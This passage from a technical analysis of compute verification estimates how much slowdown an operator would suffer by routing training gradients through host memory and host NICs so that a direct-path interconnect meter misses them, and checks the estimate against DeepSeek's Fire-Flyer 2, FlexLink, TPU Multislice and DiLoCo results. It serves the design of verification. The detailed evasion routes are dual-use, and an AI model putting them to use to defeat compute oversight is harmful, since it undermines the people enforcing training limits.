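The training software may already be using the host link. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes training runs that keep some intermediate results in host memory and bring them back when needed. A small copy from host to GPU could get stuck behind one of these much larger transfers. Staged gradients would compete with them for the same link.

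On a machine whose CPU and GPU share one memory, staging also uses memory bandwidth that the GPU needs for its calculations. On the DGX Spark, the GPU reads the original data from the shared memory and writes a copy to the host buffer, and the NIC then reads the copy. Each byte sent therefore takes three memory operations, and each byte received takes another three. If the network carries 25 GB per second in each direction, staging needs 150 of the Spark's 273 GB per second of memory bandwidth.

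### Sockets and the CPU

Sockets normally copy the data again, from the staging buffer into the operating system's buffer. This adds one read and one write, so each byte needs four memory operations instead of two. In the 24-channel server, the extra copy halves the limit from 29 to about 14 GB per second per GPU in each direction. Some newer socket features avoid the copy in certain cases.

Staging without sockets also used to require an extra copy. Unat and colleagues explain that GPUs and NICs once needed separate areas of pinned memory, which is host memory that the operating system keeps in a fixed place so devices can use it. The CPU had to copy data from the GPU's area to the NIC's. NVIDIA later removed that copy by letting the two devices share one area. Software that starts from ordinary memory instead of pinned memory still causes an extra copy.

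With sockets, the CPU also has to process the data as it passes. The speed depends on the CPU, the packet size and how much of the work the NIC does. If, for example, one CPU core can handle 5 GB per second, eight GPUs would keep about 45 cores busy at 14 GB per second in each direction. At 50 GB per second in each direction, they would need 160 cores, even if host memory could keep up. Cores assigned to this work would not be available for preparing training data. Software that adds up gradients on the CPU, such as DeepSeek's HFReduce, needs additional memory operations and processor time.

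The limits below are for an eight-GPU H100 server with 24 channels of DDR5-4800. They are theoretical maximums for traffic between servers, in GB per second per GPU in each direction.

| Part of the path | Limit |
|---|---|
| GPU's PCIe link | 64 |
| Compute NIC | 50 |
| Switch's link to the CPU, serving one GPU and its NIC | 32 |
| Switch's link to the CPU, shared by two GPUs and their NICs | 16 |
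| Host memory, no socket copy | 29 |
| Host memory, with a socket copy | 14 |

If each GPU has its own link from the switch to the CPU, host memory is the slowest part, and staging runs at about 60 per cent of the direct rate. This falls to about 30 per cent with sockets or with two GPUs per link.

Bhimani and colleagues warn that NCCL can silently switch to sockets if its software container has no access to the RDMA devices. They checked the logs of all 148 launches that used two machines to make sure this had not happened.

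### What the measurements show

*Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication* (De Sensi, Pichetti et al., 2024) provides the most detailed published comparison. The tests covered three supercomputers: Alps (NVIDIA GH200), Leonardo (NVIDIA A100) and LUMI (AMD MI250X). The table gives one-way link speeds in GB per second and counts each MI250X as two GPUs, as LUMI's software does.

| System | Between two GPUs in a server | GPU to CPU | Network, per GPU |
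|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 150 | 450 | 25 |
| Leonardo | 100 | 32 | 12.5 |
| LUMI | 50 to 200 | 36 | 12.5 |

For transfers within a server, De Sensi and colleagues compared several direct methods with staging through host memory. Staging achieved as little as a tenth of the direct bandwidth. However, their staging program was a simple baseline that used pinned memory but no pipelining. It copied all the data into host memory, passed it to the process that controlled the second GPU, and only then copied it into that GPU.

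On Leonardo, link speeds explain much of the tenfold gap. Staged data crosses PCIe twice at 32 GB per second. If the crossings happen one after the other, the path can carry at most 16 GB per second, compared with 100 over NVLink. Pipelining the crossings could raise that limit to 32, so the measured gap overstates how much staging would slow transfers for an operator with well-written software.

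It also applies only within a server, because between servers the direct path has to go through the network too. In all three systems, the link from GPU to CPU is at least two and a half times as fast as each GPU's share of the network, so it is much less likely to be the slowest part.

Staging can even be faster for small messages. On LUMI, one communication library sends small messages between GPUs in the same server through host memory, with the CPU reading and writing GPU memory directly. In an all-to-all, where every GPU sends different data to every other, the library was up to three times as fast as AMD's RCCL for small transfers. On Leonardo, a message between two servers on the same network switch took about 1 microsecond from host memory to host memory, and about 2 from GPU memory to GPU memory. A staged transfer would also need copies between GPU and host, which the 1-microsecond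 figure leaves out.

De Sensi and colleagues also came close to testing NCCL and RCCL with and without GPUDirect RDMA. On Alps and LUMI, the default settings allowed GPUDirect RDMA only when the GPU and NIC were near each other in the server. Allowing it over longer distances doubled all-to-all speed and tripled all-reduce speed. Unlike the simple baseline, this comparison used production software with pipelining. However, the tests weren't designed to isolate staging, and some transfers may already have used GPUDirect RDMA under the defaults.

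Speed also depended on which processor cores the library could use. On the same two systems, the job scheduler had restricted each process to certain cores, and letting the library ignore that restriction made the all-reduce up to six times as fast on two or more servers. Using GPUDirect RDMA more widely than the default had a smaller effect, so someone running a poorly configured test could easily blame staging for a slowdown caused by CPU settings.

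Traffic from other jobs can slow the direct path by a similar amount. On Leonardo, it halved the speed of an all-reduce across 1,024 GPUs. A verifier therefore can't conclude from a slow all-reduce that an operator is staging traffic through the host.

The DGX Spark is a recent example of a machine that has to stage its network traffic. In tests by Bhimani and colleagues, splitting a model over two machines with tensor parallelism typically gave 1.59 times the peak throughput of one machine. It also cut the time between tokens to 52–73 per cent of the single-machine time.

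These were inference tests on small desktop machines, which process each layer more slowly than data-centre GPUs. On faster GPUs, the same delays would take up a larger share of the time. But the result shows that staging can work even for tensor parallelism, whose traffic is the most sensitive to delay.

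## Calculating what the detour costs a training run

To calculate the slowdown from these capacities, a designer has to compare them with the time a training step spends on computation. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s, in 128 servers of eight. Each server holds one copy of the model, split across its eight GPUs with tensor parallelism. Each step processes 4 million tokens, and each GPU achieves 400 TFLOP/s (400 trillion arithmetic operations per second).

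That speed is realistic. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on a tool for modelling AI hardware, cites Meta's report that Llama 3 training ran at 38 to 43 per cent of the theoretical speed of 16,384 H100s. An H100's theoretical speed is about 990 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so Meta achieved roughly 375 to 425 TFLOP/s per GPU.

### Moving the gradients

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass that calculates the gradient. The computation in one step therefore takes:

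6 × 70 billion × 4 million ÷ (1,024 × 400 trillion) ≈ 4.1 seconds

At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 140 GB, and each GPU holds an eighth of it, or 17.5 GB. Each GPU has to combine its part with the matching parts in the other 127 servers. By the ring formula, it sends:

2 × 127/128 × 17.5 GB ≈ 34.7 GB

The eight GPUs in a server hold different parts of the gradient, so they can't reduce this traffic by summing them over NVLink first. Each server has to send about 278 GB per step.

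The table shows how long that takes by different routes. With full overlap, the GPUs compute while the gradients travel, and the step takes as long as the slower of the two. With no overlap, the step takes the sum of the two times. The figures in brackets compare each step with the direct route at the same degree of overlap.

| Route for the gradients | GB per second per GPU | Time for gradients | Step, full overlap | Step, no overlap |
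|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one 400 Gb/s compute NIC per GPU | 50 | 0.7 s | 4.1 s (1.0) | 4.8 s (1.0) |
| Staged in host memory, same compute NICs | 29 | 1.2 s | 4.1 s (1.0) | 5.3 s (1.1) |
| Staged with sockets, same compute NICs | 14 | 2.5 s | 4.1 s (1.0) | 6.6 s (1.4) |
| Staged, one 400 Gb/s host NIC for eight GPUs | 6.25 | 5.6 s | 5.6 s (1.4) | 9.7 s (2.0) |
| Staged, one 100 Gb/s host NIC for eight GPUs | 1.6 | 22 s | 22 s (5.4) | 26 s (5.5) |

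The second and third rows use the theoretical host-memory limits calculated earlier, so real times would be somewhat longer. Even so, staging through the compute NICs without sockets adds little time, from nothing to about 10 per cent. A direct-path meter would miss this traffic, and removing the host NICs wouldn't stop it.

Real training falls between the two overlap columns. The backward pass produces gradients layer by layer, so the software can send some while the GPUs calculate the rest. This pass takes about two-thirds of the computation time, or 2.7 seconds here. If the copies also divide up the work of updating the parameters, they can send each other the updated parameters during the next forward pass. But if a developer splits a step into several smaller batches, the final gradients usually become available only during the last batch, which leaves less time to overlap the transfer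 with computation.

Traffic also depends on how the software stores and adds gradients. Many developers use fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the others when it needs them. If the GPUs discard the fetched parameters after the forward pass, they must fetch them again for the backward pass, which raises the traffic by half. Meta kept the parameters in memory to avoid this, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Wang and colleagues describe training runs that add gradients as 32-bit numbers. If the GPUs also send them in that form, the first half of the all-reduce doubles in size. Each GPU then sends 52 GB, and the shared 400 Gb/s NIC needs 8.3 seconds instead of 5.6.

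### Moving the other traffic

Tensor-parallel traffic depends on the shape of the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model of nearly the same size with 80 layers, which passes 8,192 numbers per token from one layer to the next. With that shape, and 31,250 tokens per server per step, one layer's output takes up 512 MB. Tensor parallelism normally needs four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In a ring of eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of the data, so it sends:

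512 MB × 1.75 × 4 × 80 ≈ 287 GB

This is about eight times the gradient traffic. NVLink carries it in 0.64 seconds. Sending it through host memory in the same server takes about 5 seconds at the theoretical limit of 58 GB per second per GPU. An extra copy in host memory would halve that limit and raise the time to about 10 seconds. If two GPUs share a switch's link to the CPU, the transfer takes about 9 seconds.

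Little of this time can overlap with computation, because the next operation in each layer usually needs the result of the all-reduce. The 4.1-second figure already includes time on NVLink, since Meta measured training speed with tensor parallelism in use. Moving the traffic to host memory would therefore add about 4.3 to 9.3 seconds, and the step would take two to three times as long. The fixed delay in each of the 320 all-reduces would add more time.

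Pipeline parallelism needs far less traffic. Suppose the developer splits each copy of the model into two stages on two servers, which gives 64 copies. In each step, the first server sends about 1 GB of intermediate results to the second and receives about 1 GB back. Even a 100 Gb/s host NIC needs only about 0.08 seconds for each transfer.

Two stages also halve the gradient traffic, because each GPU now holds only 8.75 GB of gradients. A shared 400 Gb/s host NIC can send them in 2.8 seconds, which is less than the computation takes. However, GPUs sit idle for some of the time while the pipeline fills and empties. In a simple schedule, this adds about a fifteenth to the computation time if the copy divides its work into 15 small batches, so the delay could be shorter than waiting for the gradients.

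In mixture-of-experts models, the specialised sub-networks (experts) may be on other servers. Suppose each layer sends each token to two experts on other servers, which send the results back, and the backward pass makes the same transfers in reverse. With the width and number of layers above, each GPU sends about 41 GB per step.

| Traffic | Sent per GPU per step | Direct time | Detour time | Can computation hide it? |
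|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, one copy per server | 34.7 GB | 0.7 s | 5.6 s | Much of it |
| Tensor parallelism | 287 GB | 0.64 s | 5 to 10 s | Very little |
| Pipeline parallelism, two stages | 0.13 GB | Under 0.01 s | 0.02 s | Much of it |
| Two experts per token, in other servers | 41 GB | 0.8 s | 6.6 s | Some of it |

Tensor-parallel traffic detours through host memory inside the server, while the other traffic uses one 400 Gb/s host NIC per server. With eight experts per token instead of two, the expert traffic would take 26 seconds on that NIC, much longer than the gradients.

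An operator can therefore route gradients and pipeline traffic through the host with a tolerable slowdown and leave tensor parallelism on NVLink. This is a problem for the verifier, because the traffic between servers shows how many of them are working on the same model. A direct-path meter still records 287 GB per GPU per step on NVLink, but the 128 servers could be running 128 separate jobs. The NVLink total doesn't prove that they are training either. Reading text with the finished model takes two all-reduces per layer instead of four, so a server that reads 62,500 tokens produces the same NVLink total as one that trains on 31,250.

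### When the gradients stop being the bottleneck

If communication fully overlaps with computation, the detour adds no time as long as the gradients arrive before the computation ends. In the example, each server has to send 278 GB in 4.1 seconds, which is 68 GB per second or about 540 Gb/s, so two 400 Gb/s host NICs per server are enough. Without any overlap, a step with two NICs takes 1.4 times as long as in the direct case, and each server needs about five NICs to keep the slowdown below 10 per cent.

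Host memory can handle this rate. At four memory operations for every byte sent and received, staging 68 GB per second in each direction uses about 270 GB per second of memory bandwidth, less than a third of the 24-channel server's theoretical peak.

The general break-even depends on a few quantities:

gradient time ÷ computation time ≈ (2 × F × R) ÷ (3 × W × t × s)

F is the number of operations per second that each GPU achieves, and t is the number of tokens per GPU per step. W is the one-way bandwidth available for gradients in each server, in bytes per second, and s is the number of servers that together hold one copy of the model. R is the model's total parameter count divided by the number of parameters used for each token, so it is 1 for an ordinary model and higher for a mixture of experts. The formula assumes 16-bit gradients and many copies of the model. If it gives a ratio below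 1, computation can hide the whole transfer.

In the example, t is about 3,900 and the ratio for one 400 Gb/s host NIC is 1.4. Wang and colleagues give a similar relation, in which the overhead that their software removes from FSDP rises with total parameters and falls with active parameters and tokens per GPU.

Batch size has a large effect because the gradient stays the same size however many tokens go into it. The next table gives the slowdown relative to the direct route, first with full overlap and then with none.

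| Tokens per step | Computation | One 400 Gb/s host NIC | One 100 Gb/s host NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 s | 5.4 / 3.8 | 22 / 14 |
| 4 million | 4.1 s | 1.4 / 2.0 | 5.4 / 5.5 |
| 16 million | 16.4 s | 1.0 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 2.3 |

The break-even batch size is about 5.4 million tokens on the 400 Gb/s NIC and 22 million on the 100 Gb/s NIC. Much of the training of Llama 3.1 405B used about 16 million tokens per step. But an operator can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size each extra token improves the model less.

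Adding GPUs without enlarging the batch has the opposite effect. With 2,048 GPUs and 4 million tokens, computation takes only about 2 seconds, but each server still sends nearly the same number of bytes, so the slowdown with full overlap on the 400 Gb/s NIC rises from 1.4 to 2.7. Faster GPUs also increase the slowdown unless the network speeds up with them.

For an ordinary model, size doesn't affect the slowdown as long as one copy fits in a server, because doubling the model doubles both the gradient and the compute time. Larger models have to be spread over several servers, which reduces the slowdown. Llama 3.1 405B used 128 GPUs per copy, so each eight-GPU server had to send only about 101 GB per step. One 400 Gb/s host NIC could carry that in 2 seconds, well within the 6.2-second step. One 100 Gb/s NIC would need about 8 seconds, making each step 1.3 times as long if the transfer fully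 overlapped with computation. The detour may therefore cause the least slowdown in some of the runs that a verifier most wants to find.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the size of the gradient grows with the total number of parameters, while computation grows only with the number each token uses. If the total is ten times the number used per token, R is 10. But such a model usually needs more servers per copy, which offsets some or all of the increase. Traffic to the experts is then the greater obstacle, unless the experts all fit inside one group of GPUs connected by NVLink.

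### Training with fewer exchanges

All these figures assume that the copies exchange gradients at every step. In low-communication training, they synchronise once every H steps. Each copy then sends the total change in its parameters, and the copies combine these changes and continue from the result. The change takes up about as much data as a gradient, so the average traffic falls by a factor of H.

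The table applies this to the 70-billion-parameter example, with each server holding a separate copy of the model. It gives the average communication time per step, in seconds, for one link per server.

| Link per server | Exchange every step | H = 24 | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 5.6 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 100 Gb/s | 22 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 Gb/s | 222 | 9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
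| 1 Gb/s | 2,222 | 93 | 22 | 4.4 |

With H = 24, a 100 Gb/s host NIC adds less than a second to a 4.1-second computation, even if none of the communication overlaps with the computation. If the operator also compressed the changes from 16 bits to 4 and exchanged them every 100 steps, a 1 Gb/s management port would perform as well as a 400 Gb/s NIC does with ordinary gradients.

The operator can use these numbers only if the resulting model performs well enough. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) used formulas fitted to smaller runs to predict that DiLoCo would beat ordinary data parallelism in many settings, and it did so in tests on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo also reduced communication by a factor of more than 100.

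Google published a version of DiLoCo that keeps training when some of the hardware fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step, so each fragment was exchanged once every 24 steps. This reduces peak traffic as well as average traffic, because the copies of the model never exchange all of it at once. After each step, the software copies the model into host memory, where the system that combines the changes can fetch a fragment while the accelerators continue training.

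At 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, models trained in eight groups performed about as well as models trained with ordinary data parallelism. 5-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests when trained in groups and 70.1 per cent with ordinary data parallelism. After further training, results on individual tests differed more. The model trained in groups scored higher on grade-school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and lower on general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

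*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over slow links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Ordinary data parallelism was more than 20 times slower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, since a developer planning a large run would arrange for more bandwidth. In their simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centres, keeping the accelerators busy 95 per cent of the time took 198 Gb/s with ordinary data parallelism. The method needed 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s with changes compressed to 4 bits. Compressing to 4 bits raised the model's error by only 0.09 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for 2 bits.

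Covenant-72B is close in size to the example. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest collaborative training run across separate sites, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, trained for 30 steps and then exchanged their changes to the model as files in cloud storage. A round had 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

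The participants compressed their changes with SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). It keeps 64 of every 4,096 values and uses 14 bits for each, including its position. Each participant saves what it leaves out and adds most of it to the next round. The compressed data is 146 times smaller than the full set of changes in 32-bit numbers and 73 times smaller than in 16-bit numbers. Scher and Thiergart lacked this evidence from training a model from scratch when they assumed 100-fold compression.

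A participant has to receive up to 19 compressed changes of about 2 GB each. Doing so in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gb/s, but Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second. The numbers would fit if they meant megabytes per second. Either speed is far below that of a 100 Gb/s host NIC.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on 2 trillion tokens. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which measures common-sense reasoning (80.6 against 84.3). The models used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate how much the reduced communication lowered quality. The controlled comparisons described here stop at about 10 billion parameters.

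Other results from 2026 are less favourable to low-communication training:

- *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that exchanging only every 1,000 steps did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters, but noticeably more at 600 million and 1.5 billion.
- *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 separate copies of a 178-million-parameter model, with 30 steps between exchanges. All the low-communication methods lost ground to data parallelism as the number of copies rose.
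- *AutoLoCo* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and scored 4.25 points below data parallelism on a test of following instructions, although it did slightly better than DiLoCo.

The result on the number of copies matters most for this example, because dividing all the traffic between servers by H requires 128 separate copies. If the operator uses only eight groups of 16 servers, the servers in each group still have to exchange gradients at every step. Each GPU then sends 32.8 GB per step within its group, only slightly less than the original 34.7 GB, so the time-consuming part of the detour remains.

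Newer hardware removes much of this difficulty. In a rack with 72 GPUs connected by NVLink, a group can exchange its gradients without using the network. Using 64 GPUs in each of 16 such racks would provide the 1,024 GPUs in the example. With H = 24, each rack would send only about 11 GB per step, which a single 100 Gb/s link could carry in 0.9 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues saw slightly weaker results with 16 groups than with eight in tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, and suggest that larger models and more training data could reduce the difference.

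### Comparison with a 100-fold slowdown

Scher and Thiergart want an interconnect limit to make a large run take about 100 times as long. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also use this figure when they consider whether an operator could beat a limit simply by training for longer. The detour comes nowhere near it. If the developer in the example trains on 2 trillion tokens, the run takes 500,000 steps:

| Gradient route, full overlap | Length of the run |
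|---|---|
| Direct | 24 days |
| One 400 Gb/s host NIC per server | 32 days |
| One 100 Gb/s host NIC per server | 129 days |
| 100-fold slowdown | 6.5 years |

Slowing the run 100-fold would require limiting the uncounted paths to about 5.4 Gb/s per server, assuming an exchange at every step. If the operator exchanged 4-bit changes every 100 steps instead, that limit would fall to about 14 Mb/s, and an ordinary management port can carry many times that.

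A cap on every cable can achieve the 100-fold target. Scher and Thiergart calculate that under their 1 megabit limit, pipeline parallelism between pods could process only 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama 3.1 405B. A direct-path meter does not limit the host NICs in this way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin could detect DiLoCo even with 500 steps between exchanges, but only because they counted traffic on the network link that carried the exchanges.

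## Checking the estimate against systems that already send gradients through the host

Some developers already send training traffic through host memory, either to save money or because their hardware offers no other route. We can use their measurements to check the calculations so far, which are based mostly on link speeds and theoretical limits. The most useful cases are DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 cluster, the FlexLink software and Google's TPU clusters.

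### Fire-Flyer 2 adds up gradients on the CPU

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, built Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021, mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a cluster of 10,000 A100 GPUs in about 1,250 servers. DeepSeek chose the PCIe version of the A100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, and at first installed no NVLink. Each server has two CPUs, eight GPUs and a single 200 Gb/s NIC. NVIDIA's DGX-A100 server has nine such NICs and connects all eight GPUs by NVLink. An and colleagues estimate that their design halved the cost of building the cluster.

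To combine gradients on this hardware, DeepSeek wrote an all-reduce library called HFReduce. It works as follows:

1. Each GPU copies its gradient into host memory in chunks.
2. When a chunk has arrived from all eight GPUs, the CPU adds the eight versions together.
3. The servers exchange these sums through their NICs. They are arranged as a tree, and each CPU adds what it receives to its own sum and passes the result up. The final total then travels back down.
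4. Each server copies the total from host memory to its GPUs.

HFReduce pipelines these steps.

Suppose two servers have two GPUs each. In the first server, the gradients are (1, 2) and (3, 4), which the CPU adds to get (4, 6). In the second, they are (5, 6) and (7, 8), which add up to (12, 14). The servers exchange their sums, and all four GPUs receive (16, 20). Each GPU has sent two numbers and received two, whereas in a ring of four GPUs it would have sent and received three.

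In a ring all-reduce across many GPUs, each GPU sends almost twice the size of the gradient. With HFReduce, each GPU sends the gradient only once, so a whole-chip meter would record about half as many bytes for the same gradient, and a direct-path meter would record none. A verifier who expects the ring figure could therefore underestimate the training on a cluster that uses HFReduce by half, even if the meter counts every byte.

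### Memory limit and measured speed

An and colleagues counted how often HFReduce reads or writes host memory. The table gives the number of operations in one server, where each operation moves as much data as one GPU's gradient contains.

| Stage | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs copy their gradients into host memory | 0 | 8 |
| The CPU adds them up and stores the sum | 8 | 1 |
| The NIC sends data to other servers | 2 | 0 |
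| The NIC receives data from other servers | 0 | 2 |
| The CPU adds the data from other servers | 1 | 0 |
| The server copies the total to the GPUs | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

The last copy needs only two reads because each CPU reads the sum once, keeps it in its cache and writes it to four GPUs. An ordinary copy would need eight reads, for a total of 30 operations.

The servers have 16 channels of DDR4-3200 memory, with a theoretical peak of about 410 GB per second. An and colleagues put the practical speed at 320, or 78 per cent of the peak. Dividing by the 24 operations gives the limit for HFReduce:

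320 ÷ 24 ≈ 13.3 GB per second

The network lowers this slightly. Each server sends about twice the size of the gradient, once up the tree and once down, so a 25 GB per second NIC allows about 12.5 GB per second. An and colleagues expected about 12 in practice.

In a benchmark that summed 186 MiB of data across 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB per second. An and colleagues traced the shortfall to two GPUs in each server that share one PCIe port on the CPU. One GPU can send over 27 GB per second to the CPU, but the shared port carries only about 37 GB per second, and less when data flows in both directions. Every chunk must wait for all eight GPUs, so this pair delays the rest. An estimate based only on memory bandwidth would leave out this limit. An and colleagues also say that AMD's next generation of server CPUs still couldn't run two PCIe ports at full speed through the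 same connection.

### Why the host path was faster

NCCL, which used direct PCIe transfers on the same servers, reached only 1.6 to 4.8 GB per second in the benchmark. DeepSeek consulted engineers at AMD and NVIDIA, who blamed the CPU. AMD's Rome processors lack chained writes, which speed up direct transfers between a GPU and a NIC, so those transfers reach only about 9 GiB per second. Each GPU in a ring has to send almost twice the gradient's size, so NCCL should achieve about 4 GB per second.

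HFReduce avoids direct transfers between the GPU and the NIC by having both exchange data with host memory. The CPU handles these exchanges much better than direct transfers. HFReduce also uses the GPU's dedicated copy hardware, while NCCL takes up some of the processing units needed for training.

The single NIC also helped HFReduce in the comparison. Direct transfers shared the same 25 GB per second connection, so staging through the host lost no network bandwidth. On a DGX-A100, the GPUs can sum their gradients over NVLink and send the results through eight compute NICs. At full link speed, that would allow an all-reduce at about 100 GB per second, roughly 12 times HFReduce's best result. Fire-Flyer 2 therefore shows that a good host path can beat a poor direct one, but not how much an operator with good direct links would lose by giving them up.

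DeepSeek later joined the GPUs in pairs with NVLink bridges. Each pair now adds its two gradients before sending the result to the CPU, which roughly halves the data entering host memory. This raised HFReduce's speed to more than 10 GB per second. A direct-path meter on these servers would record the exchange within each pair but none of the traffic between servers.

### Training on Fire-Flyer 2

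An and colleagues report results for four models:

| Model | Increase in GPUs | Reported scaling efficiency | Comparison on the same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (images) | 32 to 512 | Nearly 88% | Half the time of PyTorch with NCCL |
| GPT2-medium (text) | 16 to 128 | 95% | Almost half the time of PyTorch's FSDP |
| LLaMA-13B (text) | 64 to 512 | 91% | None |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B (text, with experts) | 40 to 640 | 76% | None |

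Scaling efficiency measures the gain in training speed relative to the hardware added. If eight times as many GPUs make training eight times as fast, scaling efficiency is 100 per cent.

The VGG16 result is the clearest evidence for host staging, because the main difference between the two systems was the library that combined the gradients. An and colleagues attribute the GPT2-medium result to better memory management and more overlap between communication and computation, so the gradients' route may have mattered little. The LLaMA-13B and DeepSeekMoE-16B results appear to come from servers with NVLink bridges, which DeepSeek installed when it began training large language models, so they do not test training with host staging alone.

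The reported efficiency for LLaMA-13B also doesn't match the step times. A step took 64.118 seconds with 64 GPUs and 9.717 seconds with 512. Eight times as many GPUs made training 6.6 times as fast, which is an efficiency of about 82 per cent. The same calculation gives exactly the published efficiencies for DeepSeekMoE-16B, so the mistake is probably only in the LLaMA-13B figures, in either the percentage or one of the times.

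Even the lower figure fits the earlier estimate that gradients can go through the host without slowing training too much. DeepSeek divided LLaMA-13B into four pipeline stages. If each stage occupied one GPU, each GPU held about 6.5 GB of 16-bit gradients. If the eight GPUs in a server also worked on the same stage, HFReduce could combine their gradients in 0.8 to 1.0 seconds at its benchmark speed. That is about a tenth of the 9.7-second step, even if none of the transfer overlaps with computation.

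With perfect scaling, a step would have taken 8.0 seconds, so the larger run lost 1.7 seconds per step. Sending gradients accounts for at most about half of this loss. Idle time in the pipeline may account for much of the rest, because each copy of the model had only an eighth as much data to process per step.

The large batch of 8.4 million tokens also made the gradients easier to hide. In the DeepSeekMoE-16B results, where GPUs were added without enlarging the batch, efficiency was still 93 per cent at 320 GPUs but fell to 76 per cent at 640.

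DeepSeek's next design replaces the single NIC with one NIC for every GPU. An and colleagues attribute the change to mixture-of-experts models, which depend on fast all-to-all exchanges. This agrees with the earlier calculation for expert traffic.

### FlexLink uses the host path alongside NVLink

FlexLink uses staging on a server that also has a fast direct path. In Shen and colleagues' test on eight H800s, it moved between 2 and 22 per cent of the traffic from NVLink to host memory and NICs. At startup, FlexLink times the routes for about ten seconds. It then divides the data so that all the routes finish at about the same time, and keeps adjusting the shares during the job.

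The table shows results for 256 MB messages, with bandwidth in GB per second.

| Operation | GPUs | NCCL, NVLink only | FlexLink | Gain | Share through host memory | Share through NICs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 2 | 139 | 175 | 26% | 12% | 9% |
| All-reduce | 4 | 98 | 118 | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| All-reduce | 8 | 107 | 109 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| All-gather | 4 | 49 | 62 | 27% | 12% | 10% |
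| All-gather | 8 | 21 | 26 | 24% | 12% | 7% |

A direct-path meter would count the traffic sent through the NICs, because they read GPU memory directly, but it would miss the traffic sent through host memory. An operator who installed FlexLink only to speed up a job would therefore cause the meter to undercount by around 12 per cent in most of these cases.

Using the host path barely sped up the eight-GPU all-reduce. A ring of eight needs 14 steps for an all-reduce, compared with seven for an all-gather, and each step must wait for the previous one. The whole operation takes about 2.4 milliseconds over NVLink. To match that, the host path would have to finish each step in about 0.17 milliseconds, including the copies into and out of host memory. FlexLink found that it couldn't, and moved nearly all the data back to NVLink. Shen and colleagues suggest that a tree, which needs fewer steps,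 might work better.

As the earlier estimates showed, such delays are a serious obstacle for tensor parallelism but matter little for gradients.

Shen and colleagues also write that staging data in host memory adds "prohibitive" latency and overhead, which seems to contradict their own design. The remark is about a simple version in which the CPU manages every copy. FlexLink sends data over the same route but manages it differently:

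- It uses two buffers, so one GPU can write a block while another GPU reads the previous one.
- The GPUs check counters in memory to see when a buffer is ready, so the CPU doesn't have to coordinate each block.
- The buffers are in pinned memory belonging to the CPU nearest the GPU, which avoids slow transfers between CPUs.

They therefore object to a particular way of programming the host path. The simple staging program that De Sensi and colleagues tested had much the same weakness.

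The published shares also allow an estimate of the speed of FlexLink's host path. In a version without the NICs, the two-GPU all-reduce reached 167 GB per second with 18 per cent of the data going through host memory, or about 30 GB per second. The four-GPU all-reduce reached 116 GB per second with 17 per cent going through host memory. Each of the four GPUs sends 1.5 times the size of the data, so the host path again carried about 30 GB per second per GPU. For the eight-GPU all-gather, the estimate is about 23 GB per second, assuming that the published bandwidth refers to the data each GPU contributes.

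These speeds are 35 to 50 per cent of what the GPU's PCIe link can carry in each direction. Shen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to software overheads and gaps in the pipeline. They also found that running several rings over PCIe at once didn't help, because NVIDIA's driver often ran the transfers one at a time. FlexLink reports measurements only for single operations on one server, so it gives no training times.

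### Google's TPUs send gradients through the host by design

Google connects its TPUs in groups called slices, using fast direct links. A training job that needs more chips can run across several slices, which Google calls Multislice. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU Multislice Overview*, TPUs in different slices exchange data by transferring it to their host CPUs, which send it over the data-centre network.

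OpenXLA's *Megascale XLA* describes the software that runs all-reduces and similar operations between slices. Google Cloud's *Profiling Multislice environments* explains that when a TPU has data to send, it interrupts the host and gives it a filled buffer to transfer. The software is designed to avoid further copies in host memory, but OpenXLA warns that they sometimes happen and slow the job.

A meter that counts only direct-path traffic would miss every gradient that TPU slices exchange through the host, even though the operator is following Google's instructions. This alone is a strong reason to count host traffic on TPUs.

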